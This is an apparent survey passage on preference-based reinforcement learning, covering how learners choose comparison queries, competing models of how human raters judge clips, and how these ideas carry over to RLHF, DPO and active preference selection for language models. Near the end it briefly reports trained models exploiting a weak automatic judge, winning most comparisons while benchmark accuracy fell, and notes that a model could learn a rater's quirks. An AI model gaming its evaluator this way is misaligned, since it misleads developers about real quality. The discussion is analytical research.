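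Informative pairs can also be too rare for selection from a random batch to work well. If one pair in 100 is informative, a batch of 100 contains at least one with probability 63%. If only one in 10,000 is informative, the probability falls to 1%, and scoring the batch can't help much. The learner then needs a better source of candidates, such as policies drawn from the posterior, or a way to construct informative pairs directly. Lee and colleagues describe a learner called PEBBLE that improves its candidates by exploring without feedback to find varied behaviours before it queries the teacher. It does this because an untrained robot's clips are too similar to give the teacher much information.

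The learner also needs a posterior that accurately reflects where it is uncertain. Dropout estimates uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of a network, which avoids training several networks, but Zhou and Biyik cite earlier work showing that it approximates the posterior poorly. With a poor approximation, the learner may ask about pairs whose answers it could already predict instead of pairs it is unsure about.

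A learner can also save answers without changing how it selects queries. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, kept disagreement sampling and changed the reward network. They trained part of it to predict what happens after each action, using all the robot's experience and no extra human answers. The scores below are averages over training, where 1 means as good as training on the true reward:

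| Task | Standard network, 50 answers | Improved network, 50 answers | Standard network, 500 answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-legged walking | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Four-legged walking | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Running | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.86 |

The improved column shows the better of two versions for each task. Metcalf and colleagues say that 50 answers now achieve what previously took 500. Compared with the standard network, the averages support this claim for four-legged walking and come fairly close for the other two tasks. On two robot-arm tasks, one of the versions failed completely.

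Finally, the answers saved have to cost more than the extra computation that selection requires. Christiano and colleagues estimated that training on one Atari game cost about $25 in computing, and that 5,000 answers cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. At those prices, a selection rule that halved the number of answers but doubled the computing bill would save $18 on answers but add $25 in computing. If the answers came from a specialist paid 20 times as much, the same rule would save $360 for the same extra $25.

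## Do people answer as the models assume?

Many experiments so far have used a program in place of a human expert. Akrour (2024) points out in *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback* that most benchmarks still rely on such simulated users, and that researchers know little about how well these match real ones. If people judge by different rules from the simulated users, a learner can misread their answers however well it chooses its questions.

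### Objections to the distance model

A response model based on distance to the target can penalise a run that is different but equally good. Suppose a robot on a grid has to reach a goal two squares up and two squares to the right, and the target policy goes up twice and then right twice. Run A goes right twice and then up twice, so it arrives just as quickly. Run B goes up twice and stops, so it never reaches the goal. If the distance is the sum of the gaps between positions at each step, run A is 5.66 from the target policy's run and run B is 3. With σ = 1, the model gives the expert a 99.6% chance of preferring run B to run A.

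The model can be defended here, because Wilson and colleagues ask the expert which run is more similar to the target behaviour, and that is arguably run B. The learner is misled only if the expert answers a different question, such as which run does the job better. The expert would then choose run A, and the learner would shift its belief sharply towards policies that go right first. That does little harm here, because those policies also reach the goal. But an expert who likes both routes equally would choose each at different times, and the learner would have to treat some of those answers as errors.

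A second objection, from Wirth and colleagues, is that straight-line distance is hard to use in many tasks with high-dimensional states, and that defining a meaningful distance takes a lot of domain knowledge. For example, suppose one run matches the target in the only variable that matters and another is off by 0.5. On that variable alone, their distances from the target differ by 0.5 per step. If the state also includes 98 irrelevant variables, each off by 0.1 in both runs, the distances become 0.99 and 1.11, a difference of only 0.12. The 2012 paper allows for other distance functions, so a designer could leave out the irrelevant variables, but would have to know which ones they are. The paper's own tasks had two to four state variables, so they hardly tested this problem.

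The distance also counts actions, which people may not be able to see. In the mid-swing Mountain Car query, with pushes coded as ±1, the two runs are 20.44 apart, of which 20 comes from the pushes. A person watching a video sees the car move but doesn't see the pushes. The model predicts that the expert will almost never err, but someone who applied the same rule to the visible motion alone would be right only about 67% of the time. Christiano and colleagues similarly removed the penalties for large torques from their simulated robots' reward functions because a human supervisor can't see torques. For the car, the designer could display each push as an arrow.

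The third objection is that the 2012 expert was a program that answered according to the learner's own response model. Christiano and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether the method could work with real human feedback. A simulated expert is still a reasonable first test, since a learner that fails when its assumptions are true has little chance with people. But success can't show that the assumptions are true of people.

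Christiano and colleagues compared human answers with simulated ones for their own reward learner. On the robotics tasks, human answers ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient. On Atari games, a set of human answers often did about as well as a set of simulated answers 40% smaller. On a four-legged robot, human answers worked better, apparently because the researchers had asked raters to prefer a robot that stood upright. These results are encouraging for learning from people in general, but they don't test the distance model.

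### Ranking policies without a distance

Busa-Fekete and co-workers avoided the need for a distance by comparing policies directly. As Wirth and colleagues describe the method, the learner keeps a set of candidate policies and uses confidence bounds to decide which two to compare next. It runs both from a sampled start state and asks the expert which run is better. The estimated probability that policy A is better than policy B is A's share of wins:

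P(A better than B) ≈ (number of A's runs preferred to B's) / (number of comparisons)

An evolutionary search then uses the ranking to propose new policies, and the process repeats. The learner does not need to model why the expert prefers a run, so it does not penalize an equally good alternative route for being different.

This approach requires many more questions. If policy A's runs beat policy B's 60% of the time, it takes about 100 comparisons for A's lead over 50% to reach two standard errors. Ten policies form 45 pairs, so if every pair were that close, comparing them all would take about 4,500 answers. Confidence bounds reduce the number of questions needed for pairs with a clear winner, but the learner can't reuse earlier answers for pairs that include a new policy.

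Counting wins also doesn't measure how much better one run is than another. A policy that rides slightly more smoothly in nine runs out of ten and crashes in the tenth would rank above a policy that never crashes.

### Why both runs start in the same state

As El Hasnaouy and colleagues argued, a run can win a comparison just by starting in a better position. Suppose two cars each drive for ten steps:

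| | Car A | Car B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steps from the flag at the start, with the best driving | 20 | 80 |
| Steps from the flag at the end, with the best driving | 15 | 70 |
| Steps wasted | 5 | 0 |

Someone who looks at where the cars end up will prefer car A, even though it was driven badly. A learner that treats this answer as a judgement of the driving will infer that the expert approves of wasting steps. If both cars had started 80 steps from the flag, the bad driver would have ended 75 steps away and the good one 70. The better driver would then also have ended closer, and the answer would have been much easier to interpret.

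The 2012 distance could still be calculated for runs with different start states, because it compares each run with what the target policy would do from that run's own start. But a person may not allow for the different starts when comparing the runs.

In their 2017 survey, Wirth and colleagues wrote that they knew of no algorithm that could deal with preferences between trajectories with different initial states. But the survey lists a method that Christiano and colleagues had used to train robots and game players on such pairs. The claim is therefore too strong if it means that no algorithm could learn from these preferences, but more defensible if it means that none could tell how much of a preference was due to the initial state and how much to the policy.

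Christiano and colleagues dealt with the problem partly by telling Atari raters not to worry about how the agent had got into its situation. For example, raters were to ignore whether it had more lives or was on a later level. If the agent was already dead when a clip began, they were to treat its play as average.

Their learner was also less vulnerable because it fitted a reward to states and actions instead of inferring a policy directly. Suppose one clip shows a pendulum that starts upright and stays there, and another shows a pendulum that has already fallen. A preference for the first may have nothing to do with control, but it correctly teaches the learner that upright states are good. A policy learner would learn much less from it. Differing start states cause more trouble when the aim is to get somewhere quickly, as in the two-car example. The 2017 experiments did not include a version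 with shared start states, so they show that learning can succeed without shared starts, but not how many extra answers this requires.

### Target, reward or regret

The most common response model in later work assumes people prefer the clip that collects more reward. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) proposed that people instead judge a clip by its *regret*, which is how far it falls short of the best available behaviour.

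Let V*(s) be the total reward that the best policy would collect from state s onwards, and R(ξ) the reward collected during the clip. If nothing is left to chance, then

regret(ξ) = V*(s₀) − [ R(ξ) + V*(s_K) ]

The first term is what was possible at the start. The bracket adds what the clip earned to what is still possible at the end. A clip of perfect behaviour has zero regret, whichever perfect behaviour it shows. The probability of preferring the first clip is

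P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp( regret(ξ₁) − regret(ξ₂) ))

On the grid, with a reward of −1 per step until the robot reaches the goal, the three accounts make three different predictions:

| What the expert judges | Run A (other route, reaches the goal) | Run B (stops halfway) | Predicted preference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distance to the target's run | 5.66 | 3 | Run B |
| Reward during the clip | −4 | −4 | None |
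| Regret | 0 | 2 | Run A, 88% of the time |

With a bonus for reaching the goal, the reward account would also favour run A, but only if the clip was long enough to include the arrival.

Knox and colleagues give an example in which the reward account seems plainly wrong. One clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. The other shows a car escaping an imminent crash with a scrape. Only the scrape lowers the reward during the clips, so the reward account predicts that people will prefer the clip of the car that is about to crash.

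Regret also corrects for the start state. In the earlier example, car A has a regret of 5 and car B a regret of 0, so the model predicts a preference for car B, which drove better from a worse position. This partly answers the 2017 survey's objection, if people do make this correction.

When chance is involved, Knox and colleagues define regret by the quality of each decision rather than its outcome. Suppose an agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with even odds of winning 11 or losing 10. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so taking it has no regret, even if the agent loses. If the prize were 9, the gamble would be worth −0.5 and the safe option would be better. An error-free expert who judged by reward would rank winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so nobody could tell from their answers whether the agent should gamble. An error-free expert who judged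 by regret would prefer the gamble when the prize was 11 and the safe option when it was 9, whatever the outcome.

More generally, Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited answers based on regret always identify a reward function with the right best policies, and that answers based on collected reward may not. Mountain Car shows another way the reward account can fail. Adding 2 to the reward for every step turns −1 into +1 but changes no comparison between clips of equal length. Yet with a reward of +1 per step, the best policy is to stay in the valley as long as possible.

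The regret model takes more computation because the learner has to know the best possible behaviour under every reward function it considers. Knox and colleagues approximated that behaviour with a set of policies prepared in advance. They also acknowledge that the model assumes people can recognise the best behaviour, which is less likely in unfamiliar tasks.

### What the human studies found

Knox and colleagues tested the two accounts on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants first learned the rules of a game in which a delivery van drives on a 10 × 10 grid of roads. The van earned $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep. Each move cost $1 or $2 depending on the surface, coins added $1, and roadblocks subtracted $1. After driving the van themselves, participants each judged 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers removed people who did badly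 on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

They measured how well each model predicted answers it had not been fitted to, using a loss for which lower is better:

| Model | Loss | Typical probability given to the actual answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |
| Reward during the clip | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The last column is converted from the losses and is only approximate, because some participants answered "same". The regret model predicts people's answers better, but neither model predicts them well. Some of the remaining error may come from people answering inconsistently, and no model of this kind could remove that part.

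A more direct test used pairs with the same difference in collected reward. People's answers still correlated with how much each clip improved or worsened the van's prospects, with a correlation of at least 0.3. If people judged only by reward, there should have been no such correlation.

The choice of model mattered most when answers were scarce. With large parts of the dataset, both models led to near-optimal driving. When the researchers split the data into 20 to 100 parts, with roughly 90 to 18 answers in each, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often, although the researchers had collected some of the pairs specifically to help the reward model. Without those pairs, the reward model led to worse driving than moving the van at random.

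The study shows that people care about what a clip leads to. It is weaker evidence about teachers in general, because the researchers told participants what to value. Its main comparison also left out the distance account, so it doesn't establish whether people with a target behaviour in mind judge clips by how closely they resemble it.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines why learners that assume the reward account can work even if people judge by regret. The *advantage* of an action is its value minus the value of the best action in that state, so it is zero for the best action and negative for the others. Regret is the sum of a clip's advantages with the sign reversed. A learner that assumes regret-based answers reflect rewards can therefore fit the advantages and treat them as rewards. If the fit is perfect, always taking the best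 action gives the highest total, so the resulting policy is still right. But the answers determine these numbers only up to a constant added at each step, and that constant can make the agent prolong or cut short any task whose length depends on its behaviour. Christiano and colleagues had removed variable-length episodes for a different reason, to avoid giving the learner hints about the task.

The wording of the question can also affect how people judge. Christiano and colleagues told raters to choose the clip in which better things happen and added, "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." This instruction pushes people to judge as the reward account assumes.

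Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested such influences deliberately. They tried to make people's answers fit a chosen model in three ways:

- Displaying each clip's reward or regret brought answers close to the chosen model. This requires a known reward function, so it served only as a proof of concept.
- Training people to judge by one model also worked well. In a follow-up where people had to apply the training to a new task, answers no longer fitted one of the models, possibly because of fatigue.
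- Changing only the wording of the question helped less reliably. The effect was significant for some models in some settings.

A designer can therefore get experts to answer more as the model assumes, as well as change the model to fit how they answer. For TPQs, the obvious step would be to ask experts explicitly which run is closer to the behaviour they have in mind. The 2025 study didn't test this question, because all three of its models were based on reward.

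### When people expect the wrong future

The regret model assumes that the person comparing clips knows what can happen after each one ends. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a robot looking for treasure on a grid. In one clip it moves towards the treasure, and in the other it moves away to the left. A person who wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left re-enters on the right may prefer the second clip. A learner that knows the true layout and assumes the person does too will conclude that there is something valuable on the left.

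Marklund and Van Roy instead suggest that people judge by the *bootstrapped return*, R(ξ) + V(s_K), where V is the person's estimate of future reward and may be wrong. The learner fits R and V separately, so it can attribute an odd preference to a mistaken expectation and still recover the right goal. They support this with simulations and with a proof that requires the person's preferences between clips to be consistent with some set of beliefs about the future.

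Unlike regret, bootstrapped return doesn't subtract the value of the start state. It is −10 − 15 = −25 for car A and −10 − 70 = −80 for car B, so it predicts a preference for car A, while regret predicts car B. If the runs share a start state, the subtracted value is the same for both and cancels out, so the two models always agree when the person's expectations are correct and outcomes don't depend on chance. A shared start state helps even if nobody knows which of these models is right.

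Researchers haven't settled on one model of how people answer. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses bootstrapped return, while *SP3O* (2026) proposes a model between collected reward and regret. The *SP3O* model includes the value of what comes next but aims to avoid some of the assumptions behind regret.

### Questions people cannot judge

Some queries are too hard for people to answer, whatever criterion they use. The simplest case is a pair of nearly identical runs. Query by disagreement tends to avoid such pairs, but methods that draw both runs from the learner's current policy may produce them, because two runs of one policy differ only through randomness. Akrour raises this concern about learners that ask only about recent behaviour.

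Clips can also be too short. Christiano and colleagues found that raters needed some time to understand the situation in a short clip, while for longer clips the judging time grew in proportion to length. They chose the shortest length at which this held. Longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame, so the best length depends on whether raters spend most of their time understanding a scene or watching it.

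With human answers, the learner never got past the first level of the game Qbert. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of the game are confusing, while Akrour says the learner failed because the game is too abstract. Longer clips would help with the first problem but not necessarily with the second. The researchers had asked raters to play each game for five minutes beforehand, which may not have been enough for Qbert.

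People may also be unable to answer questions that a learner constructs itself. In an early example recounted in Settles's survey, Baum and Lang had a neural network construct images of handwritten characters for people to label. Many of the images were hybrids that people could not recognise as any character.

Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, give an equivalent example from driving. Selecting queries for information gain produced a choice between a car that repeatedly crashes into another car and one that leaves the road and drives backwards. The learner would find out from the answer how the person weighs collisions against staying on the road. But no driver would want either behaviour, and the learner would find out little about how the person likes to drive.

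Katz and colleagues chose two sets of reward weights that were both plausible and far apart, and showed the best trajectory for each. Each trajectory then made sense under some set of preferences, and the distance between the weights helped keep the two trajectories distinguishable. They used this method with 15 licensed drivers, who each answered 100 selected queries and 75 test queries. Adding a learned feature improved predictions for 14 of the 15. The study did not compare realistic queries with unrealistic ones, so it doesn't show how much realism improves people's answers.

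### Ties, "can't tell" and slips

In a TPQ, an expert who sees no difference between the two runs has to guess, and the learner treats the guess as a real preference. Suppose one candidate policy correctly gives each run a 50% chance of being chosen, and another gives the first run a 95% chance. A guess of "first" multiplies the odds in favour of the wrong candidate by 1.9, while a guess of "second" divides them by 10.

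Christiano and colleagues let raters declare a tie and counted it as half a vote for each clip. In the same example, a tie always moves the odds about 2.3 to 1 towards the candidate that predicted no preference, so what the learner gains doesn't depend on which clip an undecided rater happens to guess.

"Can't tell" differs from a tie because the rater may be unable to see what is happening, for example because the pendulum has moved off the side of the screen. Christiano and colleagues discarded these answers, as did Knox and colleagues. Discarding them avoids treating confusion as a tie, but if people are mostly confused by one kind of situation, the learner will get few answers about it.

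A person may also understand both runs and still be unable to rank them, because one is safer and the other is faster. Wirth and colleagues call such runs *incomparable* and point out that a single score for each trajectory can't represent this. Busa-Fekete and co-workers treated incomparable runs like ties, giving each an even chance of winning. This is convenient, but the learner then treats the runs as equally good even though the expert didn't judge them to be.

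Finally, people sometimes press the wrong key. The 2012 model gives such errors almost no probability on obvious pairs. If the difference in distance is 4 and σ = 1, the probability of a wrong answer is about 3 in 100,000. One slip would then multiply the odds against the true target by about 30,000, relative to a candidate target that made the mistaken answer almost certain. Christiano and colleagues instead assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the question. The probability of any answer therefore never falls below 5%, and the same slip multiplies the odds by at most 19. The 2012 formula could easily include the same allowance, which would matter most for long runs like the bicycle's.

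## Does the approach carry over to large neural networks and language models?

Developers who train a language model on preferences usually show a rater one prompt with two replies and ask which is better. This is almost exactly a trajectory preference query (TPQ). The prompt is the start state, the two replies, or *completions*, are the trajectories, and the rater's choice is the answer. The 2012 response model carries over less well because it relies on the distance between trajectories, which means little for text. Evidence is mixed on whether actively selecting queries reduces the number of answers needed.

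### A prompt as a start state

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, so it is a policy in the same sense as the car's. The state is the prompt x plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The dynamics only append that token, which leaves nothing to chance, so the probability of a whole completion y is

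π_θ(y | x) = ∏ π_θ(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1})

The parameters θ are the weights of a neural network, of which there may be billions instead of 16.

Starting two behaviours from the same state is easier with a language model than in any of the 2012 tasks, because the model can continue the same prompt any number of times.

Measuring the distance between two texts is a bigger problem. Tokens have no natural numerical values, so the learner can't subtract one from another as it does with two velocities. It could count the places where the texts differ, but the result would often be misleading. Suppose the target policy writes "The answer is 12" and each word is a token. Counting would rate the wrong answer "The answer is 13" as closer to the target than the correct answer "It is 12", because the first differs in one place and the second, whose shared words have shifted, differs in all four.

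Raters also judge something different when they compare a language model's replies. Given two explanations of the tides, a rater usually picks the better one without having a particular explanation in mind. Raters normally see the whole reply, whereas ten steps of Mountain Car show no outcome. But a reply can be part of a longer conversation, and Agnihotri and colleagues point out that users are often satisfied only after several exchanges, which a comparison of single replies doesn't capture.

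### Prompts have a distribution, pairs do not

A chatbot's users supply its prompts, so the start states have a natural distribution. This also solves part of the testing problem, because a developer can hold some prompts back. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, took 202,000 prompts from an internal repository at Google DeepMind and kept 1,000 for the final evaluation. They used these to measure how often a rater would prefer the trained model's reply to the original model's.

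However, no user supplies the two completions, and the number of possible pairs is enormous. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each prompt has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible completions of 100 tokens, and therefore 10¹⁰⁰⁰ ordered pairs. The bicycle task had about 10⁴¹⁹ pairs per start state.

Nearly all of these texts are gibberish that a trained model would never produce. Asghari and colleagues sampled each token from the five most likely, which leaves at most about 10¹⁴⁰ pairs of 100-token completions. (Always taking the most likely token would produce the same completion twice, making the query useless.) Their online learners generated 16 completions per prompt, which form only 120 pairs. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) took its candidates from 30 language models, which gives 435 pairs per prompt.

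A selection rule therefore never searches the full space of possible completions, because the models that write them have already narrowed it greatly. Since these models write competent replies, picking two at random is a much stronger baseline than it was in 2012, when random queries mostly showed aimless driving.

### Learning from preferences without a reward model

The usual way to train on these answers is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which begins by fitting a reward model. The developer then adjusts the language model to earn more reward without moving too far from a *reference model* π_ref, usually the model as it was before preference training. The second step maximises

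E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

where the Kullback–Leibler term measures how far the output probabilities have moved and β sets the price of moving them.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), or DPO, removes the separate reward model. For any reward r, the policy that maximises this expression is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

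r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x), because it is a sum over all possible completions. But a rater's choice depends only on the difference between two rewards, and both completions have the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. With y⁺ for the preferred completion and y⁻ for the rejected one, the loss for one answer is

L = −log logistic( β [ log( π_θ(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x) ) − log( π_θ(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x) ) ] )

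where logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The shared start state, which made answers easier to interpret in 2012, is essential to this derivation. With two different prompts, two unknown values of Z would remain.

With β = 0.1, if training raises the odds of y⁺ against y⁻ to ten times their value under the reference model, the model's predicted probability that y⁺ is preferred is 56%. A billionfold increase raises that probability to 89%, but over 100 tokens this takes a factor of only 1.23 per token.

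The loss has the same overall form as the 2012 likelihood:

| Part | 2012 likelihood | DPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score of a trajectory | Minus its expected distance from the policy's own runs | How much likelier the policy makes it than the reference model does, as a logarithm |
| What decides the preference | Difference between the two scores | Difference between the two scores |
| Curve that turns it into a probability | Φ, the cumulative bell curve | Logistic |
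| Weight on the difference | 1/σ | β |
| Starting point | Bell-curve prior over the parameters | Reference model |
| Computation for one answer | Many simulated runs from the start state | Probabilities of the two given texts |
| Result | Samples from a posterior | One set of weights |

The first row matters most. In the 2012 model, a candidate policy predicts that the expert will favour runs like its own. In DPO, a policy identical to the reference model predicts a 50% chance for every pair, even if it would write one completion a million times as often as the other. The rater's choice therefore means that the model should write y⁺ more often relative to y⁻ than it used to, not that y⁺ resembles an ideal reply. This suits raters who judge quality, since they often choose between two mediocre texts.

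Comparing with the reference model also reduces a weakness of plain likelihood, which can penalise a whole trajectory for one improbable action. If both models assign the same low probability to an odd spelling, those probabilities cancel out. But the loss depends only on relative probabilities, so it can fall even when the preferred completion becomes less likely, as long as the rejected completion's probability falls by a larger factor.

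DPO needs much less computation than the 2012 gradient, which on a language model would require sampling a fresh batch of completions for each of the rater's answers at every update. DPO only evaluates the two texts that the rater saw. But it produces a single model and no posterior, so a learner that chooses queries by information gain needs another way to estimate its uncertainty.

### The same idea for clips of behaviour

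Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, derived a similar loss for machines that act over many steps. They start from the regret model and assume that the ideal policy is a *maximum-entropy* policy, one that trades some reward for keeping its actions varied. For such a policy, the advantage of an action equals α log π*(a | s), where α sets how much variety is worth. Regret is built from advantages, so the reward drops out of the formula:

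P(first preferred) = exp(α · L₁) / ( exp(α · L₁) + exp(α · L₂) )

Here L₁ and L₂ are the logarithms of the policy's action probabilities, added up along each clip. (The full version gives later steps less weight.)

In the mid-swing Mountain Car query, a policy that pushes left with probability 0.8 at every step makes the ten leftward pushes of run A about a million times as likely as the ten rightward pushes of run B. With α = 0.1, this ratio gives odds of 4 to 1 that the expert prefers A.

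Contrastive preference learning is closer to the 2012 model than DPO is, because the probability of an answer depends only on the target policy and the two clips shown. Adding a reference model, dropping the discount and treating a completion as a clip gives DPO's formula. But the two clips don't need to start in the same state, since regret already accounts for the starting state.

The approach also avoids the unknown constant at each step that can mislead methods which treat fitted advantages as rewards. Its action probabilities must add up to one, so the learner can't add a constant.

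Hejna and colleagues prove that the method recovers the optimal policy when it has unlimited answers from people who judge by regret. With a finite dataset, many policies can fit the answers equally well, including some that favour actions no clip contains. In simulated tasks with a robot arm and camera images, the method matched earlier approaches based on reinforcement learning while running 1.6 times as fast with a quarter of the parameters. With more comparisons per clip, it did better than those approaches on five of six tasks. The method learns from recorded comparisons, so these results don't cover how to choose questions.

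### Does choosing the pair save labels?

*Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) lists several active methods for language models. Active Preference Learning, the rule that Oh and colleagues tested, takes its reward estimates from DPO. ActiveDPO uses the gradients of DPO's implied reward. Another method uses uncertainty about raters' preferences and also favours varied prompts.

A learner can also select prompts alone, which corresponds to choosing the start state. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, did this with a reward model that predicts which of a prompt's completions would win against which. Reported savings differ widely:

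| Study | What it selects | Baseline | Labels needed | Who answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asghari and colleagues | Pairs | RLHF with 200,000 labels collected in advance | Fewer than 20,000 | A reward model trained on human choices |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Pairs | Datasets built with a fixed rule | As little as one sixth | A language model |
| Guo and colleagues | Prompts | The full UltraFeedback dataset | Labels for 10% of the prompts | Accounts differ |
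| Oh and colleagues | Prompts and pairs | Random selection with the same budget | No consistent saving | Reward models and language models |

The tenfold saving in the first row reflects more than active selection. The baseline collected all its comparisons from the original model, while the new method, tested on a model with 9 billion parameters, updated both models after every 64 answers. It also added a small positive number to every training signal, without which online training eventually collapsed. On top of these changes, it used an ensemble's uncertainty about the reward to select pairs. Asghari and colleagues also built an online version that picks two of the 16 completions at random. This is the right baseline for active selection, but the tenfold figure isn't measured against it. They also extrapolate to a thousandfold gain at a million labels.

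Melikidze and colleagues' result seems to contradict the principle that a learner should ask about what it can't predict. They estimated each completion's reward with a margin of error and compared several selection rules. Suppose completion A has a reward of 2.0 ± 0.1, B has 0.0 ± 0.1 and C has 0.9 ± 0.5:

| Pair | Plausible chance that the first wins | Width of that range | Upper end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
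| A and B | 0.86 to 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.90 |
| A and C | 0.62 to 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| C and B | 0.57 to 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.82 |

A rule called InfoMax selects the widest range, so the query compares C and B. The new rule, DeltaUCB, selects the highest upper end, so the query compares A and B, even though the answer is fairly predictable. DeltaUCB and a related rule based on random draws from the posterior gave better results than InfoMax, random selection and the other rules.

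This is probably because each answer both shows what raters prefer and gives the language model a labelled pair to train on. A reward model may already rank A above B before the language model has learned to write like A. A clear contrast is then useful for training even if the answer adds little information about raters' preferences.

Asking for answers to the preference queries seems to help. One baseline pairs a reply from a small model with one from a much larger model of the same family and assumes, without asking anyone, that the larger model's reply is better. Melikidze and colleagues found that data built this way worked well only for DPO.

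Oh and colleagues' rule also favoured large gaps but produced almost no improvement. The results may differ because they drew candidates only from the model being trained, whereas 30 models of very different sizes offer much larger contrasts. Oh and colleagues themselves suggest that the current model's replies are already informative and that a pretrained model needs little steering. They leave open whether the result holds for models of 70 billion parameters or more.

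Guo and colleagues' rule favours prompts whose completions differ in quality. If a prompt asks for the capital of France, all the completions may be equally good. The reward model then predicts about 50% for every pair, and training on the prompt changes little. The rule uses the variance of these predictions across a prompt's pairs, which measures how much the completions differ, not how unsure the learner is. Training on the top tenth of prompts gave better results than training on the whole dataset. But the reward model exists before selection starts, and new answers don't change the ranking, so the result is good evidence for designing the source of queries well and weaker evidence for adapting it as answers arrive.

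Guo and colleagues call the labels in that experiment human annotations, but Melikidze and colleagues describe UltraFeedback as synthetic data in which a judge model scored the replies. In the other three studies, automatic raters answered every query.

Automatic raters can reward the wrong thing. When Oh and colleagues used a weak reward model as the judge, their trained models often beat the original model in more than 90% of comparisons, while their accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than ten points. Asghari and colleagues used a much stronger simulated rater, but the same rater answered the queries and judged the final replies, so a model that learned the rater's quirks would have scored well.

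Human raters would also slow the process down. At 64 answers per update, 20,000 labels take about 313 rounds. If collecting the answers and updating the model took an hour per round, the run would last about 13 days. Agnihotri and colleagues call online active learning with preference data infeasible in practice, because developers usually collect preferences in fixed batches.

### Finding the best policy from old and new comparisons

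Agnihotri and colleagues (AISTATS 2026) therefore study a learner that begins with N recorded comparisons and can then ask K more questions. It doesn't know the reward or the dynamics. Only the final policy counts, not mistakes made while learning. The policy's *simple regret* is how much less total reward it is expected to earn than the best policy.

They describe the rater with two numbers. β is how consistently the rater picks the trajectory they consider better, and λ is how well the rater knows the true reward. A rater with high β and low λ makes the same mistakes every time, which most of the response models discussed so far don't allow for.

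Their algorithm, Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning (PSPL), works as follows:

1. Use the recorded comparisons to form a posterior over rewards and dynamics.
2. Draw two combinations of reward and dynamics from it, and compute the best policy for each.
3. Run each policy for a full episode and ask the rater which run is better.
4. Update the posterior and go back to step 2. After K questions, return the best policy for the most probable reward and dynamics.

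This is close to a learner that the 2012 experiments did not include, one that draws pairs from the posterior without filtering them. Unlike TPQs, its queries compare full episodes that begin in the task's own initial states. The designer therefore doesn't have to supply a distribution of start states, but the rater has more to watch.

Exact posterior draws are usually too hard to compute, so the practical version fits the model twice per question and uses the two fits in place of two draws. Each fit randomly leaves out about a quarter of the new answers and 40% of the recorded ones, and perturbs the prior.

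For S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, Agnihotri and colleagues prove that the simple regret is, up to logarithmic factors, at most proportional to

√( S² · A · H³ / K )

Halving this bound takes four times as many questions. The full bound also contains a factor that shrinks exponentially with the number of recorded comparisons, and this part seems too optimistic. With 1,000 states, ten actions and 100 steps, 200 recorded comparisons from a near-perfect rater and one new question would limit the regret to about 0.0002 out of a possible 100. But those recordings contain at most 40,000 visits, so they miss at least 60,000 of the 100,000 combinations of state and time step, and the policy constructed in the proof acts at random where it has no data. The bound can only be right if the recordings cover the situations that matter, and the printed formula has no term for this coverage.

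In the experiments, PSPL had lower regret than two earlier methods on Mountain Car and on RiverSwim, a small task about swimming against a current. It also did better than DPO trained only on recorded comparisons, and it still outperformed the earlier methods when the learner had wrong values for β or λ. Each result averages five runs with simulated raters. One of the earlier methods was at a disadvantage because it received no recorded comparisons. Both earlier methods also adapt their questions, so the experiments don't show how many fewer answers PSPL would need than random selection.

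The test closest to large generative models used Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of more than 500,000 human choices between two images made from the same prompt. The image generator starts from noise and removes it in 50 steps, which Agnihotri and colleagues treated as a trajectory. They used 50,000 of the human choices as recorded comparisons, then ran 100,000 rounds of new questions for each group of similar prompts. They used a weighted sum of two automatic quality scores both to answer all the new questions and to grade the final images. PSPL's images scored higher than those of the one earlier method they could run at this scale, and training took about 6% longer.
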